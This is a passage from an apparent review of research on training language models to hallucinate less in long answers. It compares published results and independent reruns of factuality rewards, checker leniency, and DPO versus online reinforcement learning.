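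The answers also became much shorter. For Qwen3-8B, the answer, not counting the reasoning, shrank by 63%, while measured recall fell by only 3 to 6 points, depending on the version of the method. Recall stops rising once an answer has K supported claims, so cutting supported claims beyond K doesn't lower it. Some of the missing text was surely padding or error, but a reader who wanted detail might lose more than the drop in recall suggests.

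### Why do the results conflict?

An independent test also found a large gain. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested VeriScore as a competing reward, in effect rerunning a simplified version of another group's method. Training with VeriScore reduced Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate by 21 points, close to the 23-point reduction that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported for Llama. Two papers have therefore reported reductions of more than 20 points, and two have reported almost none.

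The choice of model can't explain the difference in results. The FactGRPO rerun used the same Llama model as the original, and Luo and colleagues tested the binary reward on Qwen3-8B, one of the two models in the original binary-reward paper. Precision on biographies rose from 23.8% to 54.2% in that paper but fell from 30.7% to 29.6% in the rerun.

The metric explains more, at least for Llama. The next table compares average precision, calculated from the two papers' detailed results, on the five benchmarks they share.

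| Llama-3.1-8B | Original paper (%) | Rerun by Luo and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.0 | 62.9 |
| After training with the three-term reward | 65.8 | 63.0 |

The two papers' scores for the model differ by 21 points before training, nearly as much as the disputed gain, but by only 3 points afterwards. The biggest gap is on Factory-Hard, where the untrained model's precision was 22.2% in one paper and 58.9% in the other. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say that even leading models reached only about 40% on this benchmark, so GPT-5 was probably a much more lenient checker than VeriScore's small models.

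A lenient checker would reduce the measured gain if the original training had partly taught the policy to avoid true claims that VeriScore tends to reject, because such claims would count as errors in the original test but not in the rerun. Nobody has tested this, though it would be easy to score the original model's answers with both checkers. The checker's leniency can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised method still gained 7 to 11 points in precision with the GPT-5 checker on the two models above. The metric also can't explain the FactGRPO rerun. On general instructions, the untrained model's precision was about 60% in both the original and the rerun, but training raised it by 19.5 points in the original and 2.8 in the rerun.

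The small training budget is the most likely explanation for the rerun's small gain. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues observed that answers and reasoning grew much longer early in training. In the rerun, the number of claims per biography fell slightly, which suggests that training hadn't reached that phase or had gone differently. The gain was roughly a tenth of the published one, in line with the smaller budget, but this may be a coincidence, since gains rarely grow in proportion to training steps and the reward had barely changed.

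The budget for the reruns by Luo and colleagues is unknown, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. The original papers' results also call for caution, because their developers could adjust their recipes until they worked. A full-length run by an independent group would be more informative than another small one. The code and data for the three-term reward are public, so the main obstacle is the cost of the hardware.

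### Does online training itself help?

The most quoted comparison comes from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Their DPO model reached a precision of 67.8% with a win rate of 37.8%, while their main online model reached a precision of 68.1% with a win rate of 54.4%. Precision is almost the same, so the main evidence for online training is its higher win rate. But the online reward included a term for relevance, whereas the researchers chose the DPO pairs by precision alone. For each prompt, they paired the two answers that differed most in precision, provided that their lengths were within about 10% of each other.

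A fairer comparison uses the online model trained on precision alone. Similarly, Chen, Asai and colleagues trained models with DPO and with online reinforcement learning, using VeriScore to rate both sets of answers. For the Qwen models, precision in the table is one minus the hallucination rate, and quality is the AlpacaEval score. For Llama, quality is the win rate over the original model.

| Model | Precision before → DPO / online (%) | Quality before → DPO / online (%) |
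|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 → 67.8 / 69.7 | 50.0 → 37.8 / 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.1 → 46.6 / 59.4 | 54.7 → 53.0 / 42.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33.8 → 41.3 / 53.1 | 41.7 → 39.6 / 38.4 |

For Llama, online training had a small advantage in precision and a larger one in win rate. The online model also gave more supported claims per answer (30.0 versus 25.7). For the Qwen models, online training raised precision by about 12 points more than DPO did. It also made the 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score much lower, but the 4-billion-parameter model lost only about one point more than with DPO.

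These results favor online training, but they don't show how much fresh rollouts help, because neither paper equalized the checking or compute used by the two approaches. DPO might have done better with more pairs or a second round of sampling. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker results to errors that remain in the preferred answers, since even the best of eight answers from the original model can contain many false claims.

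The large difference in the headline win rates may come mostly from the relevance term. Adding it to online training raised the win rate by 11 points, a larger change than switching from DPO to online training on precision alone. A developer could also choose DPO's preference pairs by both relevance and precision, much as FLAME does. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues didn't test DPO with such pairs, so their experiment doesn't show that keeping answers relevant requires online training.

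The comparisons in the previous section gave mixed results. Online training had a clear advantage in recall when Li and colleagues used checklist rewards, but none when Zhang and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence.

Amatya and colleagues found no difference between online and offline methods on their benchmark. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because neither group of methods clearly differed from the untrained model. Each of the five methods also had its own reward and training data, and these differences could easily hide a real difference between online and offline training.

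The models in these two sets of reruns had at most 14 billion parameters, except for FLAME, which had 70 billion. Neither paper trained a leading commercial model, so their results don't show how often current products hallucinate in long answers, or whether a factuality reward would help a model that already makes far fewer mistakes.
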